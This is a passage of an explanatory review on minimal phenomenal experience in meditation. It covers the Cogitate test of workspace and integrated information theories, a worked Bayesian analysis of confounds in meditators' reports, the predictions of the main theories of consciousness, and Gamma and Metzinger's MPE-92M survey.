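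The 256 participants looked at images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. Participants pressed a button only when they saw one of two rare targets, so they did not respond to most images. This helped separate brain activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with performing a task. The researchers recorded 120 people with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 patients with electrodes inside the skull. They tuned their analyses on a third of the sample and tested the predictions on the rest.

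| Question | Prediction by IIT supporters | Prediction by GNWT supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers find information about what a person sees? | Mostly in posterior cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal data | In prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but prefrontal cortex carried little or no information about orientation |
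| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Posterior activity lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some posterior activity lasted, and prefrontal cortex responded to the appearance but not the disappearance |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within posterior cortex, for as long as the image lasts | Prefrontal cortex and the areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The registered measure supported neither prediction, though an exploratory one found brief prefrontal connections |

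In the electrode recordings, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using posterior activity and about 70 per cent using prefrontal activity. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The computer could also identify the orientation of a face with about 95 per cent accuracy from posterior activity, but not from prefrontal activity.

The biggest problem for GNWT was the missing response at the end of the image. When a face vanishes and leaves a blank screen, the viewer's experience changes, so the workspace should have responded. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses to both the start and the end of the image. The method could detect such pairs of responses, because it found them in visual areas. The biggest problem for IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony within posterior cortex, since the theory holds that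 the state of the whole network specifies the experience. IIT's supporters reasonably blame the sparse coverage of early visual cortex, which had only 12 electrodes, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. IIT passed the test on duration, but only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked how long the image lasted, and information about orientation faded early.

#### Criticism of the study

The New York Times (2025) reported that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper and doubted that it meaningfully tested the theories. He thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would look. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 people, that called IIT pseudoscience and complained that the experiment did not test the theory's fundamental claims. The psychologist Joel Snyder objected that other theories could have generated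 the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues largely accept this limitation. They tested claims by each theory's supporters about where consciousness is located in the brain, because the mathematical core is hard to test directly. They acknowledge that supporters could change the location and keep the core.

A defence of GNWT, *GNW theoretical framework*, points out that the predicted burst of activity did occur when images appeared, even when they were irrelevant to the task. It also argues that the study could not test the theory's central claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every image was clearly visible. This is a fair criticism of any positive conclusions drawn from the study, but it does less to explain the missing response when images disappeared. A process that is necessary for conscious experience should be present when someone is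 clearly conscious of a change.

The failure to find orientation in prefrontal cortex is weaker evidence. According to *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, fine visual detail may be harder to decode there because the cells do not form an orderly map of the visual field. The methods might have missed detail that was present. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* likewise draws a lesson about measurement more than about the theories.

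Neither side has given up. When the consortium presented its results at a conference in 2023, the presenters quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that no one changes their mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who admired the study, told The New York Times that the best hope is for other people to change theirs. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* describes a second experiment, in which players absorbed in a video game sometimes fail to notice images in the background, which lets researchers compare seen and unseen images. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) extends the comparison to monkeys and mice.

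Researchers studying MPE could adopt much of this approach. Before anyone collects data, GNWT and IIT supporters could write down what they expect to find in the brain of someone in pure awareness and what would count as failure. Researchers without a stake in the outcome, or in meditation, could do the analysis. Precise timing would be harder to achieve. In the Cogitate study, the researchers knew when each face appeared and could safely assume that participants saw it. In a meditation study, only the meditator can say that the state occurred and roughly when it began, so after a failed prediction, a theory's supporters could always say that the meditator was mistaken.

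### Confounds

The Cogitate study also illustrates a problem with every kind of evidence about MPE. While a face was on the screen, participants experienced it, but their visual systems were also processing it, and some of that processing might have occurred without experience. Brain activity that lasts as long as the image could therefore reflect the experience or the processing that occurs without it.

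Processing is a *confound* here, meaning a factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result by itself. A confound must meet both conditions. If a meditation centre gave blue cushions to its advanced students, cushion colour would vary with meditation experience, but it would not be a confound, because a blue cushion doesn't make anyone report pure awareness. Tiredness might well lead to such reports, but if everyone in a study were equally tired, it could not explain why one group made more of them than another.

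An invented example shows how much damage a confound can do. Suppose a researcher thinks that the probability of a contentless experience during a particular sitting is 0.2. If the experience occurs, the meditator reports it with probability 0.8. If it does not, the meditator reports it anyway with probability 0.1. Writing *E* for the experience and *R* for the report, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the experience occurred, given the report:

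P(*E* | *R*) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

In 100 such sittings, we would expect 20 with the experience and 80 without it. The 20 would produce 16 reports and the 80 would produce 8, so 16 of the 24 reports would be true. A report therefore raises the probability that the experience occurred from 20% to about 67%.

Now suppose that the meditators have trained with teachers who describe pure awareness often and admire students who attain it. This raises the probability of a report without the experience from 0.1 to 0.6, and everything else stays the same:

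P(*E* | *R*) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

There are now 64 reports in 100 sittings, and the same 16 are true, so a report raises the researcher's probability that the experience occurred only from 0.2 to 0.25. Training might also make people better at recognising the experience, but even if trained meditators reported it every time it occurred, the probability would rise only to about 0.29.

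A report is strong evidence when people are much more likely to make it if they had the experience than if they didn't. Untrained meditators are eight times as likely to make it if they had the experience, but trained meditators are only one and a third times as likely. How much a report should convince someone also depends on how probable they thought the experience was beforehand. A sceptic who started at 0.02 would reach only about 0.14 after hearing a report from an untrained meditator, so two researchers can agree on how reliable the reports are and still disagree about whether to believe them.

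Recruiting more trained meditators would not solve the problem. After ten thousand sittings, the researcher would know precisely that about 64 per cent end in a report of contentless experience, but the figure would be the same if the experience never occurred and the training led people to report it that often. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher needs to find out how often people report the experience without having it, for example by studying people who have learned the same descriptions but never practised the meditation.

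## What the main theories predict

Even a true report of pure awareness counts against a theory only if the theory rules out such an experience or implies something false about the brain. Supporters of the main theories have said little about MPE, so others have had to work out many of the predictions.

A theory's predictions also depend on which of its claims one includes. Its *core* is a claim about what consciousness is or requires, for instance that the brain must broadcast information. *Auxiliary assumptions* link the core to measurements, for instance by specifying which brain areas do the broadcasting or how the broadcasting shows up in an EEG.

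### Global neuronal workspace theory

The brain processes far more information than a person is conscious of at any moment. According to GNWT, information becomes conscious when workspace neurons, which have long-range connections, select it, amplify it and broadcast it to the rest of the brain, making it available for speech, memory and planning. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who presents the theory in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), calls the sudden start of this process *ignition*. Some workspace neurons fire and encode what the person is conscious of, while inhibition silences the others.

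Srinivasan points out that if people are conscious of whatever the brain broadcasts, then someone conscious without any content would be conscious while the brain broadcast nothing. GNWT therefore rules out experience that is contentless in the strongest sense.

GNWT could still allow pure awareness if the brain were broadcasting something unusual. The theory covers experiences that are not perceptions, such as Dehaene's example of knowing that one has just made an error. Knowing that one is awake might be another. A meditator whose workspace held only a representation of alertness might well call the experience empty, because it would include no sights, sounds or thoughts.

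Srinivasan considers a similar idea, that the workspace might represent itself, and objects that this representation would still be content and that the brain would need attention to maintain it. GNWT's supporters can accept the first point, since their theory requires some content. The second is harder for them to answer, because they hold that consciousness requires attention, while meditators often describe pure awareness as effortless. But attention doesn't always feel like effort, as when people absorbed in a film attend to it closely without trying.

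Bachmann (2014), in *Accounting for Pure Consciousness*, mentions another possibility, that *gating* by the thalamus might keep all the usual content out of the workspace. The thalamus is a brain structure that relays most sensory signals to the cortex and can block some of them. Gating would explain why the meditator sees and hears nothing, but not why a person with an empty workspace is conscious at all, so GNWT would still need something like alertness for the brain to broadcast.

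That would give alertness a new role in the theory. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* that GNWT began as an account of which contents become conscious and treated a person's overall state, such as being awake or drowsy, as a background condition. Its supporters would have to say how a brain that broadcasts its alertness differs from one that is merely alert.

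One difference should be in the frontal and parietal areas. Dehaene expects any conscious content to involve active neurons in prefrontal cortex and connected regions, so researchers should be able to find information about alertness there during pure awareness. Overall activity could still be low. If the predictions for the Cogitate study carry over, activity should burst when the state begins and again when it ends, with little in between.

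If researchers found no such activity, GNWT's supporters could say that it involved too few neurons for the equipment to detect. They could also deny that the meditator was conscious at the time. On that view, the workspace ignited only after the meditation ended, with the thought "I was aware of nothing".

### Higher-order theory

Higher-order theorists start from the *transitivity principle*, which Lau and Brown discuss in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* According to this principle, a perception is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of having it. Consciously seeing red, for example, requires a first-order state that represents something red and a higher-order state that represents the person as seeing red. The higher-order state does not itself have to be conscious.

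This seems to leave no room for pure awareness. A blog post, *Is Pure Consciousness Possible?*, gives a version of the argument:

1. Consciousness requires a higher-order thought about a lower-order one.
2. In pure awareness, there is no lower-order thought for it to be about.
3. Therefore, pure awareness is impossible, unless a thought can be about itself.

A higher-order theorist could reject premise 2. A meditator may have no thoughts or perceptions and still have a first-order representation of being alert. If a higher-order state represented that first-order state, the meditator would be conscious only of being alert.

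The other option is to deny that a higher-order state needs a target. Critics had asked what would happen if a higher-order state represented someone as seeing blue when they had no such perception. The philosopher David Rosenthal and others replied that the higher-order state determines what the experience is like, so it would be just like seeing blue. Ned Block objected that this undermines the transitivity principle, which was supposed to explain how a first-order state becomes conscious, because in this case there is no first-order state.

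Lau and Brown argue that such *empty* higher-order states probably occur. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid visual hallucinations but know that they are hallucinating. In rare cases, they have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. Lau and Brown assume for the sake of argument that first-order visual states depend on feedback to this area, a view Block favours. If so, these patients have visual experiences without the corresponding first-order states.

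Lau and Brown also discuss experiments in which first-order states exist but seem too weak to explain the experience. Rahnev and colleagues showed people striped patterns, with stronger contrast in unattended places so that participants detected the patterns equally well everywhere. Participants still said "yes, I see it" more often for the unattended places, whether or not a pattern was there. When they judged which way the stripes tilted, they also rated the unattended patterns as more visible. Lau and Brown take this to show that the experience was stronger than the first-order signal.

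Neither case is decisive, because the patients may have first-order states in undamaged visual areas, and the participants may just have been more inclined to say yes about places they were not watching. Lau and Brown find the second explanation unconvincing, partly because a similar effect persisted in a follow-up experiment despite feedback about the correct answers.

Even if Lau and Brown are right, an empty higher-order state lacks only a target and still has content. The patient who hallucinates a face has a higher-order state that represents seeing a face. To explain pure awareness, the theory needs a higher-order state that represents someone as being aware without representing them as seeing, hearing or thinking anything. Lau and Brown's cases don't show that such a state is possible, though they weaken the argument that it is impossible.

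The sense of self is a further problem. If a higher-order thought has the form "I am seeing red" and determines what the experience is like, every experience should include some sense of "I". Some newer versions of the theory avoid this because, as Mudrik and colleagues summarize them, they require only an automatic estimate of how reliable a first-order signal is. Such an estimate involves no "I", but it does seem to need a signal to assess.

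Higher-order theorists generally expect the relevant activity in prefrontal and perhaps parietal areas, so these areas should stay active during pure awareness while the sensory areas are quiet. If prefrontal activity fell, the theorists could reply that representing bare awareness takes very little activity, or that the parietal areas represent it.

#### Awareness that includes itself

Some philosophers think that an experience is aware of itself and needs no second state to represent it. Coseru (2024) defends this *reflexive* view in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*. The view makes an experience without an object easier to understand, because awareness itself would remain after all other content had gone.

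However, Coseru does not accept that any experience lacks a subject. He discusses Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who suffered a head injury in a car crash and later described a "something" that "had no I as its subject and no content as its object". In Coseru's view, nobody could undergo such an experience, let alone report it, unless it had been given to someone.

If Sullivan later remembered the experience, he must have been the one who had it, but it doesn't follow that he had any sense of himself at the time. Coseru would reply that being *for* someone is part of what makes a state conscious, but that is the point in dispute.

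### Representationalism

Representationalism is a philosophical view, not a theory of the brain. According to its strongest version, what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. Part of its appeal is that representation seems easier to explain than experience. There is little mystery, for example, in how the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature. If experiences are also representations, they may be no more mysterious.

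Bachmann offers pure awareness, which he calls pure consciousness, as a direct counterexample:

1. If representationalism is true, every experience represents something.
2. Pure consciousness experiences occur.
3. They represent nothing.
4. Therefore, representationalism is false.

He thinks that most other philosophical theories have no special difficulty explaining an experience of nothing. Identity theorists, for example, hold that experiences are physical events such as the firing of certain neurons. They have to explain why one such event is an experience of nothing, just as they have to explain why another is an experience of red. Representationalists, by contrast, have to explain how an experience of nothing is even possible.

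The philosopher Rocco Gennaro has suggested that these experiences still involve some concept, such as "unity" or "nothingness". Bachmann answers that people use these words only afterwards, to describe what happened. He admits that he can't prove this to anyone who has never had the experience, but he cites a Buddhist discourse in which the "dimension of nothingness" is a stage on the way to the final goal.

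Bachmann is right that a word in a description need not correspond to a concept in the experience. But he needs the stronger claim that the experience represented nothing, and memory is poor evidence for that. Meditators may remember whether they were thinking about unity, but they can't tell in the same way whether their experience represented something without concepts, as a pang of hunger might represent the body's need for food.

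One of Bachmann's own examples suggests what that could be. He says that a feeling of fatigue is about a certain poor condition of body or mind. If tiredness can represent a lack of energy, then a feeling of clear wakefulness can represent alertness, and premise 3 is false. Bachmann accepts that representationalists have more ways to respond than it first appears, but he thinks the drawbacks of these responses are too great and rejects their view.

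Representationalism makes no specific prediction about the brain during pure awareness. If representationalists propose that the experience represents alertness, the experience should usually change when alertness does. If it didn't, they could propose that it represents something else, but each such revision would weaken their case.

### Recurrent processing theory

When light reaches the eyes, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and the brain registers shapes, colours and even faces. According to recurrent processing theory, this sweep is unconscious, and conscious vision begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, forming loops that bind the features into an organised scene. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who presents the theory in Mudrik and colleagues, holds that these loops are enough for experience even if the person is not attending and can't report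 anything.

Even if sensory loops are enough for experience, it could still arise in another way, so pure awareness would contradict the theory only if the loops were also *necessary*. Someone who held that stronger view would have to find active loops in the meditator's sensory areas, perhaps without any stimulus, or deny that the meditator was conscious. Supporters of the weaker view can say that theirs is a theory of perception and that pure awareness is outside its scope.

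The theory does make one definite prediction about meditators who have their eyes open or sit in a room with a ticking clock. If they really have no visual or auditory experience, the feedback loops in the corresponding brain areas must have weakened or stopped, though the forward sweep may continue. If the loops are as strong as usual, the theory implies that the meditators are seeing or hearing without being able to say so.

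Lamme could accept that result because he does not treat introspection and report as the best evidence of experience. But the more freely supporters overrule reports, the less they can use reports to test the theory.

### Integrated information theory

Neurons keep firing in deep sleep, and in some epileptic seizures they fire as much as they can, but people lose consciousness in both cases. IIT's supporters conclude that consciousness depends on how neurons can affect one another, not on how much they fire. The IIT entry in Mudrik and colleagues describes the neurons that support consciousness as in a state of causal "readiness", whether or not they are active.

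This is why IIT makes the unusual prediction, which Srinivasan quotes, that the cortex may support experience even when it is almost silent. A neuron that is silent but able to fire still affects the causal structure. Similarly, a smoke alarm's silence is evidence that there is no smoke only if the alarm works, because smoke would then have set it off.

In a system of two units, *A* and *B*, each unit can be on or off and copies the state the other had one step earlier. If both are off, they stay off. But if *A* had been on, *B* would have come on next, so *A*'s being off makes a difference to *B*.

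To measure the difference, suppose first that *A*'s state were settled by tossing a coin. *B* would then be off at the next step with probability ½. Given that *A* is in fact off, *B* will be off with probability 1. The difference in bits is

log₂(1 / ½) = 1.

Now suppose that someone disables *B*, so that it can never come on. *B* will be off with probability 1 whatever *A* does, and the difference is

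log₂(1 / 1) = 0.

A recording would show two silent units in both cases, but they would form a causal loop only in the first. IIT's full measure of consciousness, Φ (phi), takes account of causes as well as effects, and of how much the whole system does beyond what its parts would do separately. But this simpler example shows why IIT predicts that disabling silent neurons would change an experience even though no neuron's activity changes.

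It also shows why the experience could be vivid even without faces, voices or thoughts. When the neurons that contribute these are silent, the few active neurons still belong to a large causal structure, as long as the cortex is ready to respond.

During pure awareness, then, much of the cortex could be unusually quiet but still able to respond. Researchers can test for this by sending a magnetic pulse through the skull and recording the EEG. In awake people, the pulse sets off a long response that differs between areas, whereas in deep dreamless sleep the response is brief and uniform. The response during pure awareness should resemble the waking one. An EEG study of meditators has tested the prediction of low activity.

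High activity during pure awareness would be only weak evidence against IIT, because the theory implies only that a nearly silent cortex *can* be conscious. Its supporters could say that the meditator's experience had more content than the meditator realised. A simple response to the magnetic pulse would be stronger evidence against IIT, though supporters could reply that the response is only an indirect sign of Φ.

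One of IIT's axioms is that every experience is structured, so an experience with no parts or relations would contradict the theory. Supporters can point out that people often describe pure awareness as vast. A feeling of open space has structure, even if the space is empty. But Metzinger proposes that MPE includes no experience of space, so the state that IIT can most easily explain may not be the one he means.

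### Metzinger's tonic alertness hypothesis

GNWT, higher-order theory and representationalism can each accommodate pure awareness by treating it as a representation of alertness. Metzinger proposed this idea specifically to explain pure awareness. In his account, physical arousal helps provide tonic alertness, a capacity for sustained attention. The feeling of wakefulness arises when the brain represents this alertness.

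The brain has to regulate its arousal, for example to manage sleeping and waking, and it can do so better if it can predict how arousal will change. In an early version of the hypothesis, which Srinivasan describes, Metzinger suggested that the brain therefore models the signal from the *ascending reticular arousal system*, a network that starts in the brainstem and activates the cortex. The model would seem empty because this signal carries no information about any object.

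Metzinger later described MPE as a model of tonic alertness, which he links to the *cingulo-opercular network*, a set of areas that includes parts of the frontal lobes. An alert person can perceive, attend and find their bearings, even when doing none of these things. According to Metzinger, the brain represents this openness to knowledge, and this produces the feeling of knowing that meditators report.

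The hypothesis therefore allows experience with almost no content and predicts activity in the systems that maintain alertness. But finding such activity would be weak evidence, because these systems are also active during ordinary tasks such as doing a crossword. Researchers would need to show that the brain *represents* its alertness. Tonic alertness changes over minutes or hours, so they could check whether reported wakefulness rises and falls with it.

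Metzinger's hypothesis can accommodate pure awareness in deep sleep, an apparent counterexample because alertness is then low. Representations can be wrong, so a sleeping brain may represent itself as alert, just as an amputee may feel a missing hand. This reasonably explains an occasional mismatch. But if reported wakefulness and measured alertness regularly differed, there would be little reason to think that one represented the other.

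### Active-inference accounts

*Active inference* is a mathematical framework for modelling perception and action. It treats the brain as having a model of the hidden causes of its sensory signals, such as a house that reflects light into the eyes. The model's levels range from lower ones for brief, simple features, such as an edge between light and dark, to higher ones for lasting, abstract features, such as who someone is.

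The brain adjusts its beliefs so as to reduce a quantity called *variational free energy*, which Whyte and colleagues write as

*F* = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*)] − **E**<sub>*q*(*s*)</sub>[ln *p*(*o* | *s*)].

*s* stands for the hidden causes, *o* for the sensory signals, *p*(*s*) for the belief before the signals arrive, and *q*(*s*) for the belief afterwards. The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved, and the second, accuracy, measures how well the new belief accounts for the signals. Free energy is low when the new belief explains the signals well and differs little from the old one. The *precision* of a belief is roughly how confident the brain is in it.

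#### Lowering precision level by level

In *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, Prest and Berryman (2026) use this framework to explain how experience could become simpler during meditation. Buddhist texts and experienced meditators describe a subtle mental tension that accompanies perception, which a trained person can release. Prest and Berryman propose that releasing it lowers the precision of all beliefs at one level of the model.

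Suppose a meditator is looking at a house, and the brain gives "house" a probability of 0.95 and "car" 0.05. Releasing the tension moves both probabilities towards 0.5. Acting on such an uncertain belief would be risky, so gathering information becomes more valuable than pursuing a goal. Most people might get up to take a closer look, but a meditator has a strong habit of sitting still. The remaining option is to examine the evidence one level down, here the object's shape.

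Normally, information about the shape would restore confidence in "house". The meditator instead releases the tension at this level too, and the process moves down again. Prest and Berryman suggest that thoughts about oneself fade first, then the names of objects, then the objects themselves, and finally lines and edges. Further down, they place the states that Buddhist texts describe as boundless space, boundless consciousness, nothingness, and "neither perception nor non-perception". They treat the last of these as minimal experience and connect it with the arousal system in the brainstem. They explain cessation as the end of experience when precision falls too low even at this level.

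Their main evidence for a downward movement comes from *binocular rivalry*. If one eye sees a house and the other a car, people usually see one and then the other, with brief mixtures in between. In one study of Buddhist monks, these mixtures lasted unusually long in one monk, and another study found more of them in long-term meditators. This fits the idea that meditation weakens beliefs about whole objects. It is much weaker evidence about the levels at which nothing visual remains, and Prest and Berryman leave open which areas of the cortex might be involved there.

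#### Awareness of awareness

Sandved-Smith proposes a different model in *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025). In this model, the brain also forms beliefs about its own processing, such as how much confidence it is placing in its perceptions. During MPE, the brain's observations of its own processing have high precision, while preferences about what should happen have little influence. In full absorption, the brain gives almost no weight to the senses. The remaining prediction is nearly perfect because the fact of being aware hardly changes, so free energy is very low.

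Sandved-Smith derives several other features of MPE from this. If beliefs barely change from one moment to the next, little time should seem to pass. If good feelings arise when free energy falls faster than expected, bliss should be strongest as the state begins and then fade. The model also predicts that the brain will use less energy during MPE, with less activity in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, a frontal area involved in mental effort.

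The prediction about bliss is useful because the model could easily have implied something else. The model's account of timelessness is less impressive because Sandved-Smith built the model to fit descriptions from Metzinger's survey, many of which mention timelessness.

The two active inference accounts use the same mathematics but locate minimal experience differently. Prest and Berryman place it at the bottom of the model, after confidence has disappeared from the levels above. Sandved-Smith places it in beliefs about the model itself, which are held with high confidence. A result that refuted one account would therefore not refute the other, or active inference itself. Whyte and colleagues stress that active inference is not a theory of consciousness, though they think existing models of conscious perception imply a minimal one.

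### When a prediction fails

Suppose that researchers test GNWT by recording meditators' EEG during reported pure awareness. They expect raised gamma power at the front of the head, and they find that it has fallen. They did not derive this expectation from the core claim alone. They also assumed that broadcasting involves prefrontal cortex, that it raises gamma power enough for electrodes on the scalp to detect, and that the meditators were in fact in pure awareness during the recording. If *C* is the core, *A* the auxiliary assumptions taken together and *P* the prediction, then

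(*C* and *A*) implies *P*, but *P* is false, so *C* and *A* are not both true.

Logic does not settle which of them to reject. GNWT's supporters could keep *C* by saying that broadcasting something as simple as alertness produces too little gamma power to detect. They would have more trouble giving up the role of prefrontal cortex. Dehaene says it is a mistake to equate GNWT with claims about prefrontal areas, but he also says a key claim of the theory is that prefrontal neurons represent every conscious content.

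The better established the auxiliary assumptions were, the more the failure should count against the core. Suppose someone gives *C* a probability of 50 per cent before the experiment. Gamma power is certain to rise if *C* and *A* are both true, and has an even chance of rising otherwise. If this person was 90 per cent sure of *A*, the failed prediction should reduce their confidence in *C* to about 9 per cent. If they were only 20 per cent sure of *A*, their confidence in *C* should fall to about 44 per cent.

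Many auxiliary assumptions in research on MPE are largely untested. Nobody has measured what broadcasting alertness looks like, or confirmed that a quiet EEG means a quiet but responsive cortex. Rejecting such an assumption after a failed prediction is reasonable if its replacement can be tested separately. For example, GNWT's supporters might predict that electrodes inside the skull would detect the broadcast that scalp electrodes missed. If they changed the assumption only to protect the theory, and the new version predicted nothing else, they would make the theory harder to test.

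### The predictions compared

| Theory | Core claim | Can there be experience with almost no content? | What the brain should be doing | What defenders could say if the evidence goes the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNWT | Experience requires global broadcasting | Yes, if the brain broadcasts something, such as alertness | Representing alertness in prefrontal and parietal areas | The signal was too weak to detect, or the meditator was unconscious |
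| Higher-order theory | A state is conscious if the mind represents itself as being in it | Yes, if a higher-order state represents alertness or bare awareness | Monitoring itself in prefrontal or parietal areas, with quiet sensory areas | Monitoring takes little activity or happens elsewhere |
| Representationalism | What an experience is like depends on what it represents | Yes, but never with no content at all | No specific prediction | The experience represents something the meditator did not recognise |
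| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback loops in sensory areas are enough for conscious perception | Not ruled out, unless the loops are also necessary | Showing weak or absent sensory feedback, if there is no sensory experience | The theory covers only perception, or the report is wrong |
| IIT | Consciousness is integrated causal structure | Yes, and it can be vivid, but it must have some structure | Possibly firing very little, while still responding to a pulse in complex ways | The experience had more content than reported, or the measure is a poor guide to Φ |
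| Tonic alertness hypothesis | MPE is the brain's model of its own alertness | Yes | Maintaining and representing alertness | The brain misrepresented its alertness |
| Prest and Berryman's account | Meditation lowers the precision of beliefs level by level | Yes, just before experience stops | Becoming less active in higher areas first, then in sensory areas | The levels correspond to different brain areas |
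| Sandved-Smith's model | MPE is precise awareness of awareness, with very low free energy | Yes | Using less energy, with less prefrontal and anterior cingulate activity | The link between free energy and brain activity is wrong |

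## Questionnaires and written accounts

How the theories can explain pure awareness depends on how much it contains. If meditators in this state still feel calm, the brain has something to broadcast, as GNWT requires, and the experience may have something to represent, as representationalism requires. To find out what the state still contains, researchers have surveyed meditators, collected their written descriptions and compared their teachers' books.

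### The MPE-92M survey

For *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* (2021), Gamma and Metzinger ran an online survey in five languages from January to April 2020. Metzinger emailed the link to committed meditators and asked them to pass it on, and later invited meditation groups around the world through social media. The first 1,000 people to answer every question could claim €50.

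Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 2,257 (91.5 per cent) said they had experienced pure awareness at least once, 131 said they had not, and 78 did not understand the concept. Only those who said yes went on to the main questionnaire, and many of them stopped partway. Of the 3,627 total responses, Gamma and Metzinger kept 1,403, nearly all from people who had said yes and answered at least 86 of the 92 items.

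These 1,403 people came from 57 countries, but 55 per cent lived in Germany and only 13 lived in India. Their median age was 52. About 77 per cent meditated regularly, most often in the Buddhist traditions of Vipassana or Zen. Some 46 per cent called themselves spiritual but not religious or not affiliated, while 23 per cent were Buddhist and 23 per cent Christian.

The 92 items came from Metzinger's reading of the literature on pure awareness and from pilot studies with advanced meditators, most of whom also practised Vipassana or Zen. Each participant picked a single experience, preferably one in which pure awareness stood out or one they remembered especially clearly. They rated it on each item using a slider from 0 to 100.

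On average, participants rated items about wellbeing and relaxation highest and the item about pain lowest. When asked whether pure awareness was the simplest kind of conscious experience they knew, they gave a median rating of 80. This fits Metzinger's hypothesis, though he and Gamma warn that an experience can seem simple without being simple by any objective measure.

The questionnaire also checked reliability with two items that asked about a non-visual quality of radiance in almost the same words, except that one also mentioned "self-luminosity". Only about half of the participants gave the two items ratings within 10 points of each other. The extra word may explain some of the difference. Gamma and Metzinger also suggest that people's idea of pure awareness may have shifted as they worked through the items, so that some ended up rating a different state from the one they started with.

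### The twelve factors

Gamma and Metzinger used *factor analysis* to find out which answers tended to go together. The method treats a person's rating of an item, *x*, as

*x* = λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + … + λ₁₂*f*₁₂ + *u*,

where *f*₁ to *f*₁₂ are the person's scores on twelve underlying factors, each *loading* λ shows how strongly the item goes with that factor, and *u* is whatever the factors leave unexplained. The item about experiencing the passage of time, for example, has a loading of 0.76 on a factor about time and effort, and the twelve factors together account for 66 per cent of the variation in people's answers to it. For the item about whether they could put the experience into words, the figure is only 7 per cent.

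| Factor | What its main items ask about |
|---|---|
| Time, Effort and Desire | Time passing, trying, wanting something |
| Peace, Bliss and Silence | Relaxation, peace, ease, wholeness |
| Self-Knowledge, Autonomous Cognizance and Insight | Awareness that knows itself and arises by itself |
| Wakeful Presence | Being alert, here and now |
| Pure Awareness in Dream and Sleep | Whether it happened in a dream or in dreamless sleep |
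| Luminosity | Brightness and radiance |
| Thoughts and Feelings | Thoughts, images, emotions, memories |
| Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness | A void, and a knowing that belongs to nobody |
| Sensory Perception in Body and Space | Objects, movement, bodily sensations |
| Touching World and Self | A quality like touching and being touched |
| Mental Agency | Knowing that one could think or direct attention |
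| Witness Consciousness | A passive or impersonal observer |

Different statistical criteria gave between four and fourteen factors. Gamma and Metzinger chose twelve because it separated features they considered distinct while leaving enough items to support each factor. Together the twelve factors explain 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. When Gamma and Metzinger restricted each item to one factor, the model scored about 0.71 on a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good.

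Gamma and Metzinger regard the factor about emptiness as evidence that people can be aware without any sense of being someone. But a factor shows only that some answers are correlated. In a survey of people who said they had seen a ghost, ratings of "pale", "cold" and "silent" might well form a factor. That would show how people describe ghosts, but not that ghosts exist. The evidence for selfless awareness is the reports themselves, and the factor analysis adds little to it.

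The factors also show that participants differed in how much thought, effort and perception their experiences contained, because items can form a factor only if people answer them differently. The instructions allowed for this, since other experiences could be present at the same time. The 1,403 responses therefore can't all be treated as reports of an empty mind. Gamma and Metzinger accept this, and say that some participants seem to have described ordinary meditation, with a goal and a sense of trying to reach it.

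### What people wrote

At the end of the questionnaire, participants could describe an experience of pure awareness in their own words. They submitted 1,171 reports, of which 841 were usable, and Metzinger selected more than 500 for his 2024 book.

The written reports contain details that rating sliders can't record. One person wrote that it was "as if the pause between thoughts grows very long, but without waiting". We learn from this that the thoughts stopped and that the writer did not expect them to return, which is more specific than a low rating for "thoughts". Another writer insisted that pure awareness "is not an experience at all", which, taken literally, would mean that it isn't a form of consciousness. But the writer may have meant that nobody seemed to be having the experience, and a researcher can't tell which from the sentence alone.

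Gamma and Metzinger conclude from a preliminary reading of the 841 reports that pure awareness can set off joy, relief, gratitude or awe but is not itself an emotion. They also found that some participants described rare and dramatic episodes, although the instructions said that peak experiences were not the main interest. Asking for a clearly remembered experience may have encouraged this, because people remember impressive events best.

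Metzinger arranged the book by theme, with chapters on topics such as silence, wakefulness and timelessness. It is a good guide to what people say about pure awareness but not to how often they say it, particularly as he chose the reports himself and has his own theory. *Book review* (2026), in the *Journal for Person-Oriented Research*, praises the richness of the descriptions but criticises aspects of his model. The participants also wrote these accounts after reading the questionnaire, so they could have borrowed phrases they had just rated, such as "an emptiness that has awoken to itself".

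### What teachers write

In their synthesis of expert texts, Woods and colleagues compared three practices that aim for a contentless state. In Shamatha, a Tibetan Buddhist practice, meditators train their attention on an object, which they let go of at a very advanced stage. In Transcendental Meditation (TM), they silently repeat a mantra until they lose awareness of it. In Stillness Meditation, which the Australian psychiatrist Ainslie Meares developed in the 1960s to relieve anxiety and pain, they sit in a suitable posture and stop trying to do anything.

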